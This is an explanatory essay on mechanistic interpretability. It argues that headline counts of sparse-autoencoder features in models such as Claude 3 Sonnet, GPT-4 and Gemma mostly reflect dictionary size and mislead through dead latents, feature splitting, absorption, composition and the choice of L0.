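# Why counts of interpretable features are a poor measure of interpretability progress

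## What a feature count counts

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its predictions are good. Because no programmer writes the network's rules, nobody knows in detail how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by taking the network apart and explaining what its parts do. Since 2023, the field's best-known results have included counts of the "features" found inside a model, at first a few thousand and later tens of millions. Laboratories and their leaders have cited these counts as evidence of the field's progress. Whether they are good evidence depends on what is being counted.

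### Neurons and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. Part of every layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a single number, which is at or near zero when the neuron is inactive and larger when it fires. The layers add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from earlier layers to later ones.

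Researchers can study such a network one neuron at a time, by collecting the passages of text on which a neuron fires and looking for what they have in common. Often they find nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in an image-recognition model that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call this polysemanticity. The number of neurons in a model is easy to state because the model's designers chose it, but a polysemantic neuron has no single meaning to write down.

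The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A feature here is a property of the input that the model itself represents, such as the text being in Arabic script or mentioning a bridge. According to the hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, that is, its own weighted combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. The drawback is interference, because a feature that is present faintly resembles others that are not. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states that each feature must be active only rarely, since otherwise the interference cancels the benefit of representing more features. Most properties of text do seem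 to be rare. In the data that Bricken and colleagues used, for example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of tokens.

If the superposition hypothesis holds, a neuron looks incoherent because it takes part in many directions at once, and the features can still be recovered by finding those directions. But *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still calls superposition only a "hypothesised cause" of polysemanticity, and Bricken and colleagues themselves give a small example of polysemanticity arising without it. Their example is a model with one on-off neuron and four features, A to D, which are equally common, never occur together, and each require a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between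 two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though this model has not packed extra directions into its space.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that the field had misread the classic cases of superposition altogether. The famous feature counts predate both papers and rely on superposition, which was the reason to look for features outside individual neurons and to expect so many.

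### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of a model that is left unchanged. The SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $d$ numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of $m$ directions, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. Researchers choose $m$, called the dictionary size or width, before training.

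Many papers use "feature" both for the items in the dictionary and for the properties the model represents. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call the learned items "latents" to keep the two apart. The distinction matters for counting because the number of latents describes the dictionary, not how many features the model represents, if there is such a number.

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder computes how strongly each latent is active:

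$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and the function ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a latent is either silent or positively active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector, adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the active latents, each in proportion to its activity, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

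$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average, over billions of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which makes the autoencoder sparse because the penalty is larger for using many latents at once than for using a few. (The formula assumes directions of length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each activity by the length of its direction, which is equivalent.) The researchers control the average number of latents active on one token, known as L0, by choosing $\lambda$. Later designs control L0 more directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating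 sparse autoencoders*, keep only the $k$ most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero. Lieberum and colleagues give every latent a learned threshold and set its activity to zero below that threshold.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has activations of only four numbers, and an SAE with eight latents reads the token "Bridge" in "we drove over the Golden Gate Bridge". The activation vector is (5.1, 3.9, 0.6, 1.0). Three latents respond:

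| Latent | Activity | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| bridges | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| end of a proper name | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The other five are inactive. With the constant vector at zero, the contributions add up to (5, 4, 0.6, 0.8), and the squared error from the true vector is 0.06. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the total activity of 8 adds a penalty of 0.08, so the loss on this token is 0.14. L0 is 3.

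The calculation does not use the names in the left-hand column. An SAE produces directions and activations, and a person or another language model names them afterwards. Researchers hope that sparse latents will be meaningful, and they often are, but the loss has no term for interpretability, so training does not guarantee it. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size that uses one latent per token can reconstruct every vector perfectly, by keeping a separate entry for each, and still have no structure at all.

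Some latents also do nothing. During training, a latent can stop firing on every input, and an ordinary ReLU autoencoder then has no signal to correct it. Researchers call such latents dead. Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire over a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same rule. The sample size matters because a working latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would fail to fire in such a sample about nine times out of ten, and would be counted as dead.

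### The published counts

Three of the best-known feature counts each come from a single dictionary trained at one place in one model. The counts of live latents for the two larger models are calculated from the published shares of dead latents.

| Source | Model and place | Dictionary size | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer transformer, MLP | 4,096 | 168 latents, about 4% | 3,928 |
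| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

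The 2023 result came from a small model whose only MLP had 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on it ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents and did most of their analysis on the one with 4,096. *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's web summary of the paper, says the 512 neurons were decomposed into "more than 4000" features, but that figure is the size of the dictionary. The researchers set aside the dead latents and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million examples and behaved oddly, which left 3,636. They could only estimate how many of those a person would find interpretable. One annotator scored samples of activity from 162 latents and neurons combined.

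The same paper shows a more modest use for the count. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, found nothing satisfactory, and used a mixture of signals instead. One was the number of live latents, together with how often they fired. At that stage the count was a diagnostic for the people training the dictionary, because too many dead latents meant that something had gone wrong.

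Templeton and colleagues moved from the toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, and trained three dictionaries on the same middle layer. The "34 million" figure is the size of the largest dictionary, which has 32 times as many latents as the smallest. About 12 million of its latents ever fired in the test, only about 11 times as many as in the smallest. In all three, fewer than 300 latents are active on the average token. Templeton and colleagues again used samples to compare interpretability, this time 100 randomly chosen latents and 100 randomly chosen neurons, so there is no full count of the interpretable latents.

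Anthropic's researchers expected better training to reduce the share of dead latents, and about two weeks later Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed that it could. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. When they initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and added a loss term to revive dead latents, only 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary died. Anthropic's dictionary is twice the size of OpenAI's but has fewer live latents. The teams studied different models at different depths, so neither ranking shows which team understood its model better. Still, a ranking that flips with a change in the training recipe is an awkward basis for measuring progress.

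OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), described the result as "16 million oft-interpretable patterns". The 16 million is again the dictionary size, and the qualifier "oft" matters because the same announcement lists among its limitations that many of the latents are hard to interpret and that many fire with no clear pattern.

*Gemma Scope* instead reports a total across many SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and added some for a few layers of the 27B model and the instruction-tuned 9B model. They report more than 400 SAEs with "more than 30 million learned features in total", and say in the same sentence that many of these likely overlap. The sizes they list add up to about 33.9 million latents in 431 dictionaries, so the figure is a sum of dictionary sizes across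 layers, places within a layer, models, and dictionaries of different sizes trained on identical activations.

For example, the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model has seven dictionaries. The smallest has 16,384 latents, and each of the others is twice as large as the one before. Together they add about 2.1 million latents to the total, even though all seven describe the same vectors.

The same property can also be counted again at each layer. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a property that the model has represented by layer 5 may well still be present at layer 6, where another dictionary can pick it up. The 2B model has 26 layers with three places in each, and dictionaries of two sizes at all 78 places. If every one of those 156 dictionaries had a latent for French text, that one concept would be counted 156 times. In practice some would lack it and others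 would have several, but the total corrects for neither. The full release has more than 2,000 SAEs because it includes versions of the dictionaries at several levels of sparsity. The 30 million figure leaves out these extra versions, and including them would have multiplied it without adding to what anyone knew about Gemma.

Researchers who want to follow a computation from layer to layer need a dictionary at each layer, and the overlap between dictionaries is part of what makes the suite useful to them. But the overlap also makes the total feature count a poor description of how much anyone has discovered. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes a successor that covers every layer of five newer models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the successor's scale as over 1 trillion trained parameters and roughly 110 petabytes of stored data, which are plainly measures of effort.

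### The count as a sign of progress

When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet work, it spoke of "millions of features", which fits both the number of live latents and the dictionary size. Later statements were less careful. In April 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that "Finding and identifying 30 million features is a significant step forward". Unless he meant a later, unpublished dictionary, that figure must be the size of the largest one, in which about 65% of the latents were dead. The live latents of all three dictionaries together come to only about 15 or 16 million.

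Amodei did caution that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the features found so far are a small fraction of what is probably there. The year before, OpenAI had estimated that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. These caveats make clear that much work remains, but they still measure it by the number of features. On Amodei's figures, 30 million have been found and perhaps 970 million remain. Templeton and colleagues had a different reservation, which was that they lacked rigorous ways to evaluate whether their latents faithfully capture what the model computes. If that is the problem, finding the other 970 million features would not solve it.

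Feature counts were still being cited as a sign of progress in January 2026, when Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that researchers could now identify tens of millions of features inside Claude that match ideas people can understand. Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemma Scope* describes the tools as breaking the model into millions of features, and defines a feature as "a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept". This is a fair first picture for a general reader, but it assumes a lot, most obviously that each of those millions of features has a matching concept.

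### From a count to a claim

To examine the inference it helps to say precisely what a count of interpretable features would be. Take a dictionary of $m$ latents. Someone, usually another language model, writes a label for each latent, and a scoring procedure gives the label a mark $s_i$ for how well it fits the latent's activity. Choose a pass mark $t$. The count is then the number of latents that are alive and whose labels pass:

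$$C(m, t) = \#\{\, i \le m : \text{latent } i \text{ is alive and } s_i \ge t \,\}$$

If the threshold $t$ is so low that every label passes, $C$ is the number of live latents. If dead latents count too, the total is $m$, the dictionary size the researchers chose before training. The headline figures above are all values of $m$, so getting $C$ from them means removing the dead latents and then the live ones whose labels fail. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, about 35% of the 33.6 million latents are alive. To take two hypothetical pass rates, $C$ would be about 10.6 million if 90% of those had labels that passed, and 5.9 million if half did. A stricter scorer or a higher $t$ would lower $C$ further without any change to the dictionary or the model.

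All measurement involves choices of this sort, and they need not make a count useless. If different teams made the same choices, a rising $C$ might track something real. What it would track depends on further assumptions, which people who cite the numbers rarely state. The step from "this laboratory found more interpretable features" to "this laboratory understands its model better" can be reconstructed as an argument with six premises. The reconstruction is this report's own, not that of any author mentioned above. Premises 1 to 3 are needed for $C$ to be a number of understood features at all. Premises 4 to 6 are needed for a larger number to mean better understanding, so the argument can fail there even if the count is flawless.

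1. *Each latent stands for one feature.* Otherwise the number of latents is not the number of anything in the model. Exceptions turned up early. In the 4,096-latent dictionary at least four latents fire on Arabic and related scripts, and one of them takes over on the prefix "al-", where the main Arabic latent stays silent.

2. *A model has a definite stock of features.* To say that researchers have found a small fraction supposes a whole for it to be a fraction of. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is some ideal set which an unlimited dictionary would recover, but they declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

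3. *A passing score means that someone knows what the latent means.* A label may fit the examples used to test it and still be wrong about the latent. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that it had no good way to check whether interpretations were valid.

4. *More latents cover more of the model.* This would follow if every added latent captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. A larger dictionary can also divide up ground that a smaller one already held, which researchers call feature splitting, and the count goes up either way.

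5. *The model uses what the latents describe.* An SAE trains on activations alone and receives no information about what later layers do with them. A latent could therefore pick out a regularity in the text that passes through the model without affecting its output. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and for that reason they switched individual latents off to see whether the predictions changed.

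6. *Knowing the latents helps with something.* People want to understand models in order to do things with the knowledge, such as catching a deceptive model or repairing a faulty one. Amodei put the difficulty in two words. Suppose researchers knew every concept in a model and every circuit that connects them, he wrote: "So what?" He acknowledged that there was still a gap between the theory and its practical value.

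## What a larger dictionary adds: new, split and combined concepts

A larger dictionary picks up concepts that the smaller one missed, but it also splits old latents into narrower ones and merges separate concepts into combined ones. The total count alone doesn't distinguish these changes. A rise in the count would measure discovery if the first premise were true and each latent stood for one feature, because a dictionary twice as large would then keep every latent of the smaller one and add as many new ones.

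### Splitting

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of ordinary letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text in one of their smaller dictionaries. A larger dictionary for the same model had three in its place, an example of feature splitting: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. Readers learn from the three labels that the model apparently represents encoded text differently from other base64. But the split adds two to the count of concepts, even though the new distinctions fall within a concept that the small dictionary already had.

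Splitting can go a long way. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found a single weekday latent in a dictionary of 768. In a dictionary of 49,152 they found separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, plus a few that fire on several days. The direction of the old weekday latent lies close to the average of the day latents. So the general concept is still present in the model, but it is now spread over the directions of the specific latents and no single latent stands for it. (One theory, which the next section takes up, predicts that such lost parents return in dictionaries that are wider still.)

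Some splits are harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents in a *Gemma Scope* dictionary for words beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. They point out that both are easy to find, and that a researcher might prefer the pair or a single latent, depending on the purpose. Human inspectors have also found arbitrary splits. But even with a sensible split, the number of latents for "starts with L" is one or two depending on the dictionary.

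### Absorption

Sometimes the general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seems to mean "starts with S". It detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. It fires on many S-words but not on "short". The same dictionary has a latent for "short" and its variants, and that latent fires on the token instead.

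To find out where the model's knowledge of the first letter had gone, the researchers switched off latents one at a time and measured how well the model could still name the letter. On "short", switching off the "short" latent did far more damage than switching off any other. The researchers had separately estimated the "starts with S" direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. When they removed that direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the damage disappeared, which shows that the latent for one word had absorbed part of the general concept. The latent's cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much along the probe direction as the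 main latent normally does.

This happens because it lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other, and the activation on the token "short" is their sum. A dictionary with one clean latent for each needs both at activity 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" latent is instead turned to point along the sum, it can reproduce the activation equally well at activity $\sqrt{2}$, with the "starts with S" latent inactive, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The hole in the "starts with S" latent therefore lowers the loss by about $0.59\lambda$ every time the word appears.

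Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They built activations from four features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature exactly. They then made one change, allowing feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still perfectly recovered features 2 and 3, which had no such relationship. The team also tested hundreds of SAEs trained on real language models and found absorption in every one.

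Absorption makes latents match their features less well without changing the number of latents. The toy dictionary has four latents for four features before and after absorption, so the count is still correct even though two of the latents no longer match their features. In the real dictionary, finding everything the model uses to register an initial S would require the main latent and every word-specific latent that has absorbed part of it, but a reader couldn't tell from the label "starts with S" that these other latents exist.

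### Composition

A larger dictionary can also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, and any colour can occur with any shape. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can instead have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so that a blue square activates only one. This lowers the sparsity penalty because fewer latents fire, which is also why the penalty encourages absorption.

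Representing $p$ colours and $q$ shapes takes $p + q$ latents if each colour and shape has its own, and $p \times q$ if each combination does. Ten colours and ten shapes therefore take 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones. Adding a third independent property with ten values raises the totals to 30 and 1,000. The combined dictionary contains no new information, because the colour and shape determine the combination and vice versa. Yet "blue square" is a clear label, and a latent that fires on blue squares and nothing else deserves a high score. The count $C$ from the previous section would therefore rise from 20 to 100, even with a flawless scorer and a strict pass mark.

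Some combinations are concepts in their own right. For example, a red octagon is a stop sign, and a model of street scenes may well represent stop signs separately from colour and shape. A researcher has to compare the combined latent with simpler ones to tell whether it represents a distinct concept or only combines a colour with a shape.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method for such comparisons called SAE stitching. They used eight SAEs trained on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from one dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls when a latent is inserted, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already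 had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the latent novel. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent, meaning that it mostly repeats what the smaller dictionary already represented. Bussmann and Leask checked the shortcut for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents by adding each of the 1,536 to the smaller dictionary, one at a time.

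| Latents in the larger dictionary | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The rule works well for novel latents, 96% of which lowered the error. One of them fires on "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller dictionary, with similarities of 0.35 or less, concern words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect". On text where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises twice as much as the larger one's. Together the 657 novel latents cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. So some of the latents in a larger dictionary capture things the smaller one missed, rather than duplicating what it already had.

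The rule is less reliable for the other group, since almost a third of the supposedly redundant latents also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask admit that the 0.7 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues had to set it at 0.4 for two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries. When they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match, so about 6% would pass as novel even if the dictionary had not grown.

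In the worked pair, 43% of the larger dictionary's latents are novel. Bussmann and Leask summarize their results as about 35% novel and 65% similar. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one third are novel when a dictionary doubles in size.

These shares are of the whole larger dictionary, so they understate how much of the growth is new. The step from 768 to 1,536 adds 768 latents, and 657 of the larger dictionary's latents are novel. The other 879 cover what the original 768 covered. If one third of the larger dictionary were novel, about two thirds of the increase would be new and one third would come from covering old ground more finely. That is a good yield for a single doubling, but the extra latents spent on old ground compound. If each doubling needs a third more latents for the same ground,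 then after seven doublings, from 768 to 98,304, about 5,750 latents cover the original ground. The constant rate is an assumption, but the calculation shows how two counts of very different sizes could differ largely by repetition.

Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary that leaves out much of the repetition. They started with the 768 latents, worked upwards through the larger dictionaries, and added only latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already included. After they retrained the decoder, this "Frankenstein" SAE, with about 40,000 latents, reconstructed the activations better than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the stitched dictionaries use more latents on each token (a higher L0), which makes reconstruction easier. One with 10,485 latents has an L0 of about 110, against 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Still,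 a dictionary can hold more of the information in the activations with well under half as many latents, even though a ranking by count would place it far lower.

### Taking a latent apart

Stitching also found latents in the larger dictionary that each closely resembled several latents in the smaller one, as expected if they combined those concepts. To examine this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It learned to reconstruct each direction from a few of its own 2,304 meta-latents, using four on average.

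The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its direction breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. To check that such breakdowns were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so a large dictionary's latents break down into pieces much like the latents of a small dictionary.

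This is good evidence that many latents in a large dictionary are not basic units, but it doesn't show that they are only combinations, because the meta-SAE explains only about 55% of the variation in their directions. A model that can answer questions about Einstein presumably needs something that distinguishes him from other famous German scientists, and part of the unexplained variation may represent that difference. The "Einstein" latent may therefore be partly a new concept and partly a combination of scientist, German and famous, but it is counted as one feature.

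Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose and advise researchers to try several sizes on their task. They studied only two fairly small models and no dictionaries with millions of latents, so the proportions may well differ for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. The pressure from the sparsity penalty, however, does not depend on model size.

### Why the objective favours finer categories

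Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out what that pressure implies in general. The analysis asks which sets of latents could be optimal, in the sense that no small change to them would lower the loss. For two latents A and B the main condition is fairly simple. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, $z_A$ and $z_B$ their activities, and $\mu_B$ the average activity of B, and assume that B is sometimes silent, as any sparse latent is. Then

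$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \left[\; \min_{z_A = 0} \frac{z_B}{\mu_B} - 1,\;\; \max_{z_A = 0} \frac{z_B}{\mu_B} - 1 \;\right]$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the data on which A is silent.

An optimal dictionary can hold two unrelated concepts, but not a concept together with a special case of it. Suppose A is "dog" and B is "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is. Both ends of the interval are then −1, which forces $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must point in the same direction and are therefore the same latent. If A and B are instead unrelated, and B fires at activity 1 on 1% of tokens regardless of A's activity, then $\mu_B$ is 0.01 and the interval runs from −1 to 99, which allows any angle.

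A dictionary can avoid having a general latent and a specific one fire together in two ways, splitting and absorption. In splitting, it replaces the "dog" latent with one for each breed. In absorption, it keeps the dog latent, but that latent stops firing on labradors and so comes to mean "any dog except a labrador". Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". So if a large dictionary has latents for geometry and topology but none for mathematics, that is weak evidence about whether the model has a concept of mathematics, since the training objective would have removed the general latent anyway.

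Dorrell then argues that, given unlimited latents, splitting stops only when each ray of data has its own latent. A ray is all the activations that lie in the same direction from the constant vector $\mathbf{b}$ and differ only in strength. If an activation makes two latents fire, a new latent that points straight at it can reconstruct it alone with less total activity, as with the word "short". This applies to every activation that still needs two latents. Activations very close to $\mathbf{b}$ need no latent, because reconstructing them would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error.

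In that limit, the number of latents in use equals the number of distinct directions in the text sample, so a larger sample would give a higher count even though the model had not changed. The dictionary that best meets this objective is essentially the structureless one that Gao and colleagues warned about.

The result is highly idealized. Dorrell assumes that training finds a true optimum and that each activation gets the best possible set of latent activities, optimized separately for that activation. A real SAE has to compute them in one step with its encoder. The analysis also covers only the penalty on total activity, not designs that fix the number of active latents or give each latent a threshold. Its conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. The limit is also far away, because the proof that optimization becomes well behaved needs a number of latents equal to about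 half the square of the number of data points. The theory therefore predicts which way widening pushes a dictionary, but not how far any published dictionary has gone.

Some evidence suggests that real dictionaries satisfy the conditions. Dorrell tested the pairwise version on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using about 3,700 latents that fired often enough, and found no violations in 14 million pairs. Violations did appear on other kinds of text. For example, a latent that had tracked French loan words in English fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a particular grammatical latent fired. The two therefore formed the kind of hierarchy that an optimal dictionary would have split. The latents had fitted the text the SAE was trained on, and training on French would have favoured a different set.

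### Features with more than one dimension

So far we have assumed that a feature is a single direction, so that one latent per feature is at least possible. Some features seem to need more than one direction. In the open model Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) moved activations around this ring and found that the model's month predictions changed accordingly, which suggests that the model uses the ring as a whole.

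A latent has only one direction, so an SAE needs many latents to approximate a ring. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and only one latent fires at a time. With $N$ latents spaced evenly around the ring, the worst-placed point is at an angle of $\pi/N$ from the nearest direction, and the error there is $\sin(\pi/N)$. Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, below 0.05 takes 63, and below 0.01 takes 315. The ring is a single feature in all three cases, and the number of latents depends on how much error the researcher will accept.

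Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version. For a feature that fills $d$ dimensions, with at most $k$ latents active for it at once, an activation of size $t$ and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$, the number of latents is at least

$$C \left( \frac{t}{\varepsilon} \right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ here is a constant that does not depend on the error. For a three-dimensional feature with one active latent the exponent is 2, so halving the error at least quadruples the bound. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a handful of latents can reproduce the feature exactly. Even then, the authors show, the penalty on total activity makes it worthwhile to add more directions inside the same space. That second result applies only to this penalty, and they do not claim it for SAEs that fix the number of active latents.

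They also ran an experiment with artificial activations, each the sum of four features drawn from a set of 256. Each feature had between 1 and 16 dimensions and occupied a known subspace. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and a fixed L0 of 64 or 32, then counted how many latents were needed to account for 90% of the SAE's contribution within each feature's subspace.

| Dimensions of the feature | Latents per feature, L0 = 64 | Latents per feature, L0 = 32 |
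|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

Even a one-dimensional feature took two latents. A latent's activity cannot be negative, so a feature that varies in both directions needs one latent for each side, and we would expect roughly two per dimension for the larger features too. Dorrell derives the same pairs of opposite latents for any quantity that is active more than half the time. The number of latents rose twentyfold, to 647, when the budget of 32 became too small for the largest features. The share of variation that the SAE explained within those features' spaces fell from 92.6% to 47.1%, so the higher count did not reflect a better description.

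Something similar happens in the real model. In a published SAE for Mistral-7B with 65,536 latents, Dalili and Mahdavi selected latents by how they responded to the names of months, and got 77. There are only twelve months, and given the ring, the model may represent them as one feature, so a person could reasonably report 1, 12 or 77 features.

### When L0 is wrong

The experiment with artificial features shows that L0 matters as well as dictionary size. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too high or too low mixes concepts together. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, with a lower value giving simpler descriptions but worse reconstruction.

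Their smallest demonstration has five artificial features, each present 40% of the time, so two are present on average. Feature 0 tends to occur together with each of the others. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then trained a second SAE, starting from this correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a portion of feature 0. When feature 0 tended to avoid the others instead, the four latents took on a negative portion of it. Most concepts in language rarely occur together, so the researchers expect this negative mixing to be common in real dictionaries. Their example is a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of Harry Potter.

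An SAE with too few active latents can't represent every feature present, but it can lower its average error by mixing features that often occur together. If feature 0 usually appears with feature 3, a latent that includes some of both will give a lower error than a latent for only one of them. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct features had an error of 4.88, both at an L0 of 5. A team that chose between them by reconstruction error would reject the SAE with the correct features.

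Setting L0 too high also mixed features in these tests, but it left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. Nobody knows the true L0 for real models, but there is indirect evidence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and measured how well a few latents could detect more than 100 known concepts. Detection was best at an L0 of around 200. In a quick search of public SAEs, they found that values below 100 were very common, even for large models, and concluded that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The figure of 200 comes from two small models and depends on the detection tasks, so it may not apply to other models. But if their conclusion is broadly right, many of the latents in published totals are blends of features, including some with clear labels.

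### How often latents split or absorb

The standard measurements use first letters, because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues found the single latent that best identified a letter, then the best two, and so on, and counted a split if an additional latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits were more frequent in dictionaries with a lower L0. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows the same procedure, and accepts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. It measures composition by finding each latent's closest neighbour in its own dictionary and averaging the cosine similarities, since latents that combine some of the same concepts should point in similar directions. All these rates depend on cut-offs that people chose, as does the count of interpretable features.

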